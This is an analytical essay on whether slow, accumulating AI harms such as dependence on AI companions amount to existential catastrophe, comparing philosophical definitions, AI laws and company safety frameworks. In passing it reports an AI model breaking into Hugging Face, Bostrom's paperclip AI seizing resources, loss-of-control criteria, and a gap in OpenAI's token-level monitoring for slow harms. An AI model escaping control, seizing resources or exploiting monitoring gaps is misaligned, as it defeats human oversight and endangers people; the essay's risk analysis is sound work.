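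The alternative is to use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. The chance that the regime will last forever is close to 1 from the start, whatever the resistance believes. Greaves has in mind the kind of chance John F. Kennedy meant when he put the likelihood of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The chances of fundamental physics won't work, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1. But it is hard to say which other theory should supply the chances, since psychology, biology and political science all describe the same world at different levels. For loneliness or weakened judgement, the theory would presumably come from social science, which is not good at forecasting a century ahead.

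Either way, humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe without noticing. Convergence Analysis reaches the same conclusion and cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who describes a future that goes wrong without any distinct point at which most people recognise it. The victims in Greaves's story at least know that their lives are grim. People who became dependent on AI companions might be in a worse position, because if they were content, they would have no reason to form a resistance.

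This argument is easy to misuse. If a loss can be invisible, anyone can claim that any society has already suffered one, however happy or hopeful its people are. But with secret lock-in, an outsider could in principle check what technology the rulers have. A claim about AI companions needs a similarly checkable fact, such as a finding that people who give up their companions hardly ever make friends again, or that children who grow up with companions never learn how to make friends.

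Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody gets a chance to learn from the mistake. It might work for a slow harm, which gives people decades to notice and correct it, but not if they can't see the harm or if it damages the judgement and cooperation they would need to correct it.

### A slow loss in numbers

Greaves's version with objective chances, which she numbers Definition 4.4, suits gradual harm best because it doesn't require an event. It compares two dates. Write V₁ for the expected value of the future at the earlier date, V₂ for its expected value at the later date, and V₀ for what it would be if humanity went extinct at once. An existential catastrophe occurs between the two dates if

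V₁ − V₂ > α × (V₁ − V₀)

The fall in expected value has to exceed a large fraction, α, of the fall that extinction would have caused. Greaves suggests 90% for α but says 50% would also be reasonable, and thinks some vagueness is appropriate because the concept is vague.

Suppose the future has an expected value of 100, extinction would reduce it to 0, and α is 0.5. Suppose also that a slow social decline removes 12% of the remaining value each decade.

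| Decades elapsed | Expected value left | Share of the original lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 88 | 12% |
| 2 | 77 | 23% |
| 3 | 68 | 32% |
| 4 | 60 | 40% |
| 5 | 53 | 47% |
| 6 | 46 | 54% |

No single decade comes close to qualifying. Five decades together fall just short, and six qualify. With α at 0.9, the same decline would take 19 decades. The sixth decade crosses the threshold but is the mildest of the six, removing only about 6 points, half as many as the first. The catastrophe can only sensibly be dated to the whole sixty years.

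Definition 4.4 doesn't specify which dates to compare, and the choice can determine whether a slow decline counts as a catastrophe. An official who compares conditions every ten years only with those at the previous review will never find a catastrophe, even if almost nothing is left after two centuries. People could easily make such short comparisons by accident, because each generation tends to treat the world it grew up in as normal.

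Very long intervals have the opposite fault, because they can combine unrelated losses. If an arms race destroys 30% of the expected value and social erosion later destroys 35% of the remainder, the total loss is about 55%. A catastrophe has then occurred between the two dates, but neither process caused it alone. Anyone who blames a particular slow process has to show that the same cause operated throughout. The fairest interval probably runs from when that cause begins to when it stops or becomes irreversible, and whoever does the calculation should choose the interval before seeing the result.

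The 12% is an invented and very large figure. It describes a fall in the expected value of humanity's future over one decade, not a fall in people's happiness. Suppose humanity has a million good years ahead, and AI companions make life half as good for sixty years, after which everyone recovers fully. The loss equals 30 good years out of a million, or 0.003%. A 12% fall would require something like an extra 12% chance of losing the entire future to appear within the decade, and no study of chatbots measures that kind of risk.

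An expected value also reflects bad outcomes that are already likely. If the whole sixty-year decline were certain from the beginning, the expected value would start low and would not fall as the decline unfolded. It can fall decade after decade only if people might have changed course each time and didn't. For example, suppose the expected value starts at 100, and in the first decade people are equally likely to reform, which would raise it to 112, or to drift on, which would lower it to 88. The average of the two has to equal the starting value. With the same odds in every decade, the chance of drifting on through all six is 1 in 64.

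This largely settles the dispute between Ord's view and the idea of a slow catastrophe. If some early step makes the rest inevitable, nearly all the expected value is lost at that step. Ord is then right that there was a decisive moment, even if the suffering comes much later and nobody notices at the time. If people could have turned back at any point in the sixty years, the loss is spread over the whole period and there is no such moment. Which is true depends on how reversible the particular harm is, not on the meaning of the word "catastrophe".

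Definition 4.4 doesn't require the loss to be permanent. Greaves shows why that might matter with a deliberately unrealistic story about a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. Their suffering could outweigh all the good in the rest of the future, so the episode could be as bad as extinction without being permanent. Loneliness on a single planet could not plausibly cause suffering on that scale. A social harm that people will probably recover from can hardly halve the expected value, so in practice a slow harm has to be lasting to qualify. If people recovered against the odds, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value.

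### Three roles for a slow process

So far this section has treated the slow process as the catastrophe itself, where the loss is the way people end up living. A slow process can also make society more vulnerable to other dangers, or make it harder to recover after a disaster. People who call a gradual harm "existential" don't always say which of these they mean, and each claim needs different evidence.

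Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, complain that research on existential risk has concentrated on spectacular events that lead directly to mass death. They accept Bostrom's account of the outcome to avoid, but argue that many slower and more tangled routes lead there. Historical studies of collapsed civilisations, they point out, often describe a long decline in which many causes interact. (Bostrom suggests a reason why people might neglect such routes: scenarios that make good films come to feel more realistic than dull ones. That is a reason to look harder at dull scenarios, though it doesn't make any particular one likely.)

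Liu and colleagues borrow a distinction between hazard, vulnerability and exposure from research on natural disasters. A hazard is the external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes people likely to be harmed by it, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, as when those houses stand in an earthquake zone. Liu and colleagues treat risk as the product of all three, so there is none if any one is missing, as when an earthquake strikes an empty desert or badly built houses stand where the ground never shakes.

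Social erosion fits best as a vulnerability. In a pandemic, the virus is the hazard, and travel and crowded cities are the exposure. A population that has stopped trusting doctors, officials and neighbours is vulnerable, because fewer people will follow advice or help each other. Liu and colleagues list distrust of authorities among the cultural vulnerabilities that weaken the response to disasters. They also argue that AI could make other risks worse through trends that are not catastrophic in themselves, including unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda. These might make the public so anxious and distrustful that governments rush into bad laws, or damage international cooperation so badly that states can no longer manage engineered diseases or climate change.

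As a made-up example, suppose a dangerous shock has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, a 50% chance of reaching systems that society depends on if it occurs, and a 2% chance of causing a collapse if it reaches them. The risk of collapse is then 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1% over a century. If social erosion raises that 2% to 6%, the risk over a century rises to about 3%, even though shocks are no more common. In reality, social erosion may also make shocks more common, since a divided society may start more wars. Resilience makes almost no difference to some extreme hazards, such as Liu and colleagues' example of a physics experiment that makes this part of the universe uninhabitable.

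Slow losses could also make it harder to recover from a later disaster. Bostrom points out that a collapsed civilisation might be unable to rebuild if its predecessors had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, though surviving records of how technology works would help. Losing human skills could have a similar effect. If people had left medicine, farming and engineering to AI systems for two generations, and a disaster destroyed the power supply and the data centres, the survivors would have to relearn those skills from whatever books remained, though the loss might have done little visible harm until then.

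Suppose a society has a 1% risk of collapse over a century and a 95% chance of rebuilding if it collapses. Its risk of permanent collapse is then 0.05%. If social erosion raises the risk of collapse to 3% and lost skills cut the chance of rebuilding to 70%, the risk of permanent collapse rises to 0.9%, 18 times as high. However, Bostrom thought in 2002 that crunches were much less probable than bangs, while accepting that a collapsed civilisation might never rise again. If crunches are improbable because survivors would usually rebuild, the chance of rebuilding might stay high even after a considerable loss of skill.

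On these numbers, the eighteenfold increase lowers the expected value of the future by less than 1%. The slow process has added to existential risk without coming close to being an existential catastrophe itself. It would be one only if it made permanent collapse so likely that most of the expected value was lost before any shock arrived. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine an inescapable dictatorship that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. They date the catastrophe to the dictatorship, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk involves both a weakened society and a shock, so how much of the catastrophe to attribute to the slow process depends on how weak society had become before the shock.

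The three roles also call for different remedies. Vulnerability can fall even if the hazard stays the same, so Liu and colleagues recommend adapting to threats as well as trying to prevent them. For social erosion, that might mean maintaining local groups that can organise help when networks fail. To protect recovery, a country could store printed manuals and make sure enough people still practise essential skills without AI. Neither measure would help much if the way of life itself were the catastrophe, because there would be no shock to prepare for or collapse to recover from.

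## How laws and AI companies define catastrophic harm

An AI company needs to know what counts as catastrophic harm so that it can test for it before releasing a model. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now partly define this, and AI companies define it further in their own policies. These laws and policies differ most in how they treat harm that builds up slowly.

A hypothetical case helps compare these definitions. In a country of 100 million adults, another 0.5% of adults become emotionally dependent on AI companions each year, reaching 6 million after twelve years. Each year, this dependence kills or gravely injures one in 2,000 of them, or 3,000 people, mostly through self-harm. The 6 million also lose an average of $3,000 each in annual earnings, or $18 billion in total. A dozen companies supply the companions, and the harm is not concentrated on any one day. The numbers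 are deliberately high so that nobody can dismiss the case as too small.

### Laws built around a single incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers "frontier" models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

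The model must also have done one of a few listed things in that incident. It must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human involvement, or escaped the control of its developer or user. (The Future of Privacy Forum's summary presents these as alternatives to the 50-person threshold, but the statute requires both.)

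The law's main duties depend on this definition. Large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). A developer can cover the whole definition by examining weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control.

A threshold of fifty people is very low compared with the ten million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic had in mind. The invented case harms 3,000 people every year, sixty times the threshold, but it doesn't count because they are harmed separately. Their lost earnings don't count either, because they aren't property damage.

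Suppose one update makes a companion chatbot so possessive that 60 users seriously harm themselves within a week. A lawyer could argue that this was a single incident, much as OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 was a single release. The law would still not treat the risk as catastrophic, because the chatbot has not built a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or escaped anyone's control.

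New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will probably have the same result as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, which set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026. The final act "closely tracks" California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the amendment aligned some key definitions. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under it, so its coverage could expand somewhat, but the office can't easily extend a law about catastrophic risk to harms such as loneliness.

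### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs special safeguards, sets a much higher threshold for the size of the harm. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm does not have to come from a single incident, but OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk passes five tests.

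| Test | What it requires | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal route from frontier AI to severe harm | Probably passes |
| Measurable | Tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for harm | Doubtful, because dependence also comes from memory, product design and the user's circumstances |
| Severe | Harm on the scale above | Passes, at 3,000 people a year |
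| Net new | An outcome that was not achievable, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Arguable, since companion apps already existed but had fewer users |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Not instantaneous; possibly irremediable |

Because of the "or" in OpenAI's last test, a slow harm can pass if nobody can feasibly repair it, which is close to what would make it existential under the philosophers' definitions. In practice, though, it is very hard to show in advance that a social harm has no remedy. If dependence has reached 1% of adults, officials can still point to age limits, redesigned products and better mental health care, which may work. By the time those have all failed, most of the damage may already be done.

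Persuasion was a risk category in the first version of the framework, published in December 2023, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. The company said that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria and that many of them "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would handle them through rules against political manipulation, investigations of misuse and continued research, including on users' emotional well-being.

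OpenAI measures each major release against set thresholds for the capabilities its framework tracks. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI, advised by an internal safety group, must be satisfied with the safeguards before releasing it. Emotional well-being is outside the framework, so no research result on it triggers this process, however good the research is.

Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the 2025 revision's clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. The blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. A restored persuasion category might not have covered the invented case, because an AI companion can make someone dependent by being pleasant and always available, without persuading them of anything.

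OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, but for other reasons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is doing so because a new model called Astra was nearing the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks and because another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the "Critical" one.

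The new monitoring that came with the rewrite shows that OpenAI is preparing for sudden harms. Classifiers check every token (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This uses about 20% more computing. It is a sensible way to stop a break-in, but it could miss dependence that takes a year to develop, because there may be no single half-hour that looks alarming.

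### Systemic risk and harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the broader concept of "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must be able to spread at scale, but the definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a specific incident.

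The invented case easily meets most of that definition, but it may not meet the requirement that the risk be specific to the most capable models. A companion app can run on a small, cheap model and still be very hard to stop using. If most of the 6 million people use apps like that, the rules on systemic risk largely don't apply.

Companies can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the act. The Code lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, and the Code mentions public mental health as one area to think about. Gradual dependence can therefore be assessed under the Code, but only if the company itself identifies it as a risk.

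Nobody at OpenAI seems to have done so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with both SB 53 and the European Code, addresses only the four named risks. It includes harmful manipulation, presumably because the Code requires it, about a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the company's own framework. Manipulation gets much less attention than the other three risks, for which OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm and defines tiers of capability. For manipulation, OpenAI sets no tiers, calls its approach "exploratory", and argues that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

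That argument is reasonable for the examples OpenAI gives, such as influence operations and election interference, since such campaigns show up in how people use a model. But the examples also narrow the category, as does OpenAI's description of harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which suggests a person or group with a plan. The invented case involves no plan, unless a company's wish to keep its users counts as one.

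Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has gone further than OpenAI in addressing manipulation. The April 17, 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a "critical capability level" for manipulation, a level at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with people, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. The company labels the level exploratory and expects to revise it.

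Google DeepMind runs experiments on people to find out how manipulative a model is. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design in which researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a group without AI or to one of two groups in which a model steers them, explicitly or otherwise. The researchers then measure how much participants' attitudes and behaviour have changed. This design can detect a model that talks someone into a bad investment, but it is much less suited to finding out whether using a model will leave someone with fewer friends in three years.

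The invented case nearly meets Google DeepMind's definition, because years of conversation with a companion could change how people behave. But the company classes manipulation as misuse, in which a "threat actor" uses the model to cause harm, and the 6 million people are using their companions as the makers intended.

Google DeepMind also takes speed into account in this framework. It recommends only a moderate level of security against theft for highly manipulative models, partly because of the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" and partly because society can defend itself. In its view, stronger security would hinder innovation too much. People would have longer to react to the theft of such a model than to the theft of one that could design a virus, but the reasoning is weaker where the harm reduces their ability or wish to react.

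Another part of the framework is poorly suited to gradual harm. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, the company can consider that other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, so its own release adds little risk. That makes sense for weapons, because a terrorist who already has one capable assistant gains little from a second. In the invented case, each of the dozen companies could argue, perhaps correctly, that its share of the users, perhaps half a million people, would otherwise have gone to a competitor, but the total would still be 6 million.

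### Separate rules for companions

Legislators have mostly dealt with AI companions through separate laws meant to protect consumers and children. ZwillGen noted in 2025 that some American states were considering bills on companion chatbots alongside their bills on frontier models.

California passed both kinds of law within weeks of each other. SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The operator must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also maintain a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. For users it knows are children, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and show a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation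 or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

Better handling of suicidal users under SB 243 might well reduce the 3,000 deaths and injuries in the invented case. But the law does almost nothing for a dependent adult who is not in crisis and knows that the companion is a machine. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. These reports will provide useful data on suicide risk, but not on how many people have stopped seeing their friends.

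China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that address dependence much more directly. They cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, providers may not design these services to replace social contact or cause addiction. They must assess how dependent users have become, step in when they find signs of addiction, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. A service with at least a million registered users, or 100,000 monthly active users, needs a safety assessment.

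The Chinese draft is the only one of these texts that would clearly cover the invented case, though only one user at a time. It treats replacing human company as a harm in itself. But it would require providers to monitor the emotions of people who confide in them, in a country where the state has wide access to company data. A provider could also meet every duty to its own users while social contact across the country kept falling. For example, someone who spends an hour a day with each of three AI companions would never see a reminder that appears after two hours.

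The European act also explicitly recognises gradual harm, but only where a system manipulates or exploits people, and outside its rules on systemic risk. It bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. According to its preamble, such harm may accumulate over time.

### The case for narrow definitions

There were good reasons for the narrow definitions. A company can't comply with a duty it doesn't understand, and a court can't enforce one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the first version of New York's act imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Investigators can also count the casualties of a single incident and trace what a model did. But if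 a man loses touch with his friends over five years in which he also gets divorced, changes jobs and uses four chatbots, nobody can say with confidence which company is to blame.

Politics is another reason. If SB 53 had also covered loneliness, it might have had no chance of passing. Even without that, the bill met resistance. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists TechNet, a technology industry group, among those that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

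OpenAI also justifies its high bar by arguing that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size. The safeguards in these frameworks also suit sudden harms better than gradual ones. Holding back a model makes sense if it could help someone build a biological weapon next month, but it would do little about people's dependence on AI companions they already use. Changes to memory, notifications or age limits might do more to reduce that dependence.

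One objection to incident-based definitions is that they exclude gradual harm, however large it becomes. Under a definition like the one in California's SB 53, even tobacco would not count as a catastrophic risk, because smokers' deaths don't result from a single incident. The objection is right about SB 53 and very probably about the RAISE Act. It is too strong for OpenAI's five tests, which could cover gradual harm in the narrow case where it has no remedy, and for the European definition, which is broad enough to include gradual harm but lets the developer decide whether it counts.

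Frontier laws deal with incidents and companion laws deal with individual users. Apart from the safety assessments in the Chinese draft, nothing in them requires anyone to track dependence across a whole population. Legislators could close this gap without broadening the definition of "catastrophic". If the term covered every harm that might add up over decades, it might include harms from television and sugar, and the reports that companies file would probably become too vague to be useful.

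Requiring providers to measure the harm would fill much of that gap without settling whether it is catastrophic. OpenAI has already estimated what share of its weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. If every large provider had to publish such a figure each year, using the same method, the rise in the hypothetical case would probably be visible by the third or fourth year, when fewer than 2 million people were affected. A public body would still have to run its own surveys, because someone who used AI companions from three companies would be counted three times, and providers might mistake someone who had given up on other people altogether for a satisfied customer.

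## The argument that accumulated harms lead to collapse

Kasirzadeh argues that ordinary AI harms could cause an existential catastrophe by weakening society until it collapses. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis, in contrast to the decisive hypothesis, in which one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, causes extinction or permanent decline. One of her examples of a decisive catastrophe is Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It seizes computers, factories and power supplies to make more, and becomes harder to stop as it does. On the accumulative path, many AI systems each do limited damage in their own part of society, and none of them has to be superintelligent.

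Kasirzadeh doesn't number her premises, but the argument needs five:

1. AI systems cause many local disruptions, none of them existential alone.
2. These disruptions spread between connected systems, such as the economy, politics and the military, and make each other worse.
3. As the damage builds up, society becomes less able to correct itself.
4. A shock then causes a collapse.
5. Society never recovers from the collapse.

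If someone gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the conclusion would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Lowering only the last premise, that collapse would be permanent, to 5% would reduce the conclusion's chance to about 2%.

### How small failures become large ones

Kasirzadeh takes her vocabulary from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A perturbation is an initial disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model. Propagation is its spread along connections, for instance to programs that rely on the model's output. In a cascade, each failure sets off more, as when one power station fails and its load overwhelms the next. A threshold, or tipping point, is a level of strain beyond which a small push causes a sudden, much larger change. She compares this to a glass that shatters under increasing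 pressure.

Systems also contain feedback, in which a change affects its own cause. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) distinguish stabilising feedback, which dampens a change, from destabilising feedback, which enlarges it. When a bank gets into trouble, regulators may tighten the rules, which is stabilising, and frightened customers may withdraw their money, which is destabilising. A society loses its ability to correct itself as stabilising feedback weakens.

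Kasirzadeh gives no equations, but simple arithmetic shows how a steady decline could end suddenly. If each failure causes, on average, half a further failure, one initial failure leads to two in total, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If each causes 0.6 further failures, the total is 2.5, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. At 1 the sum has no limit, and the cascade stops only when nothing is left to fail. A society could therefore move most of the way to this threshold while its everyday problems grew only slightly.

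### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", named after the initials of five harms. It is set in 2040, when AI assistants run much of daily life and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data.

| Harm | The world in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible |
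| Insecurity threats | Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who change their behaviour in response |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth |
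| Rights infringement | Routine data collection has destroyed much of people's privacy, and AI profiling leads to systematic discrimination |

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack that hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse, and people riot as services fail. Years of fake news have left the public too divided to help restore order. AI errors that were once minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to coordinate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

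In Liu and colleagues' terms, the five harms are mostly vulnerabilities and the cyberattack is the hazard. Kasirzadeh writes that once systems are fragile enough, "a modest perturbation" could start the cascade, but the cyberattack causes blackouts on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Some of the background harms are also huge on their own. Engineered germs, for example, could kill millions of people without widespread distrust or unemployment. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much the accumulation contributes. A better test would describe a shock that today's world could absorb, such as a week-long blackout in one country, and explain why the world of 2040 could not absorb it.

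### Where social erosion would enter

AI companionship plays almost no part in this scenario. Kasirzadeh mentions "social companions" once, in a list of the roles AI assistants have by 2040, and never mentions loneliness. The distrust in the scenario comes from surveillance and fakes rather than from people no longer spending time together.

Social erosion would matter most in the days after the blackout. A diabetic woman who lives alone, for example, might be unable to keep her insulin cold. A neighbour with a generator could offer her space in a refrigerator, but may not think to do so if the neighbours have barely spoken to each other in ten years. On a larger scale, people would have to decide whether to share food and obey rationing, which is easier for those who expect others to do the same.

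Covid-19 provides some evidence on how trust affects a society's ability to handle a crisis. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* compared 177 countries up to September 2021 and found lower infection rates where people trusted one another more. If the link is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people might have cut infections worldwide by 40.3% (uncertainty range 24.3% to 51.4%). Doing the same for trust in government might have cut them by 12.9%. Standard indices of pandemic preparedness had no association with infection rates.

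The larger figure is for trust between people, which fits social erosion better than it fits the surveillance in Kasirzadeh's scenario. However, treating the link as causal is a big assumption, because trusting countries differ from others in many ways. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also found lower death rates where average trust was higher, and suggested that income inequality, combined with people ignoring public health measures, might explain the pattern. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*, which compared US states, offered a plausible mechanism by suggesting that people who trust others are keener to protect them and less afraid of being exploited.

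Research on other disasters supports this. *The Role of Trust in Disaster Risk Reduction*, a review, concludes that communities with more trust respond better and that trust helps them rebuild. *Practices Supporting Community Recovery and Healing from Climate-Related Disasters*, also a review, found thirteen studies that identify social capital, roughly the useful connections between people, as critical for recovery. But it also describes ties between people growing deeper after a disaster. A crisis may therefore repair some of the earlier social erosion, though possibly too late for people who need urgent help, such as someone who needs insulin.

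Even if trust matters as much as the Covid figures suggest, the effect falls far short of collapse. A 40.3% cut means that actual infections were about two-thirds higher than they would have been with Danish levels of trust (1 ÷ 0.597 ≈ 1.67). That is a terrible harm, yet no country's basic systems collapsed as a result. This evidence supports the idea that social erosion would make a catastrophe worse, but it provides little evidence about whether erosion could turn a survivable shock into an unsurvivable one.

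### Whether society would correct itself

The claim that AI causes local disruptions is easy to accept, since researchers have already collected hundreds of incidents. But Kasirzadeh counts only "critically significant" harms, and doesn't say how serious a harm must be to qualify.

Disruptions can spread between connected systems. The container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that connections also protect people, because a region with a poor harvest can import food. They borrow an image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties the ladders together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Connection therefore makes small failures rarer and very large ones more likely.

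It is less clear that AI harms would mostly make each other worse. Some might cancel out. People who have seen a lot of deepfakes may be harder to fool with the next one, and a bank that has survived several AI-assisted break-ins probably has better security. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but assumes that the overall trend is downwards.

Some archaeological evidence suggests that repeated trouble strengthens societies. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, studied 16 regions over 30,000 years. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period to roughly estimate population, and identified 154 downturns, when the estimate fell significantly below the expected trend. Populations with more frequent downturns lost fewer people in each one and recovered better. Causation might partly run the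 other way, since a population that recovers quickly can suffer another downturn sooner. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that many small disruptions must make a society fragile.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in a commentary on AI survival in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, explains that people might not learn from early accidents if the system absorbs them without visible damage. She uses financial crises as her model for accumulative risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. When one ran short, it could borrow from another, so the shortages caused no failures that might have prompted stricter rules. Then reserves fell below a tipping point, and the whole system became vulnerable.

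The prehistoric populations presumably felt their downturns, as hunger or the loss of neighbours, and could adapt, whereas the banks' customers felt nothing until the crisis. Social erosion looks more like the banking case, because someone who replaces a friend with a chatbot may feel no worse that evening, and neighbours who no longer know each other manage well until they need each other's help, such as during a power cut.

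Governments might not step in either. Vredenburgh considers the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. The principle doesn't specify whether regulators should judge AI systems one by one or together. Each new system adds only a tiny risk and may bring large benefits, so a regulator who judges them one by one will probably approve them all, though a regulator who judged them together might not.

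### Is the theory too complex to use?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody can track or predict the combined effects of so many small disruptions, so her theory is of little use for assessing risk. She replies that the theory's complexity is an advantage because the world is complex, and that researchers can build systems to monitor thresholds and detect early signs of instability. She also recommends computer simulations, but admits that much of this work remains to be done.

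The reply establishes that the theory might be realistic, but we still can't use it to judge how close society is to collapse. Arnscheidt and colleagues, who are sympathetic to this kind of theory, note that early-warning signals for tipping points have often worked better in hindsight than as predictions. The theory may also be impossible to disprove, because if society copes well with the next ten AI disruptions, a supporter can always say that the threshold is further on.

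Vredenburgh's banking example suggests a better reply. Since the financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests, which calculate whether a bank could survive a specified shock, such as a sudden fall in the value of its investments. They don't need to know when the shock will come or what will cause it. Vredenburgh wants similar tests for AI's effects on social systems, though she acknowledges that researchers still have to develop them. A city could, for example, switch off its AI services for a weekend and see whether hospitals, shops and neighbours managed. If they managed as well in 2036 as in 2026, that would count against the claim that society was becoming more fragile.

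### From fragility to collapse

Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* uses a demanding definition of civilisational collapse, in which nearly all the world's critical systems, including power, water, transport and government, fail for more than six months. Most of the experts Rodriguez asked thought it exceedingly unlikely that all these systems would fail everywhere after a disaster that killed half of humanity but left infrastructure intact. Some researchers, however, expect collapse at that death toll or a lower one, because systems built for efficiency break easily under large shocks.

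Kasirzadeh's scenario differs in important ways, since the cyberattack damages infrastructure and the population is already divided. Her account of how collapse happens is also fairly standard. According to Arnscheidt and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that a particular hazard may trigger a collapse, but that processes inside the society then drive it. Fragility can therefore lead to collapse, but only if the world is far more fragile than it is today or the shock is far larger than Covid-19. Loneliness and distrust alone would probably not produce either condition.

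### Whether a collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any past civilisation, so a collapse in one region could quickly spread worldwide, as Covid-19 did.

That reply is about how far a collapse would spread, but the objection is mainly about how long it would last. Spread does have some effect on recovery, because a ruined society can get help from its neighbours only if they have not collapsed too. Hiroshima, which had the rest of Japan to help it, regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb, according to A Happier World, a video channel that summarised the philosopher Will MacAskill's work on collapse. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn 2024) gives the example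 of China, which cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years by using technology that other countries had already developed. Countries that industrialised without such help took about 500 years. After a global collapse nobody could offer that help, so recovery would be slower, though not necessarily impossible.

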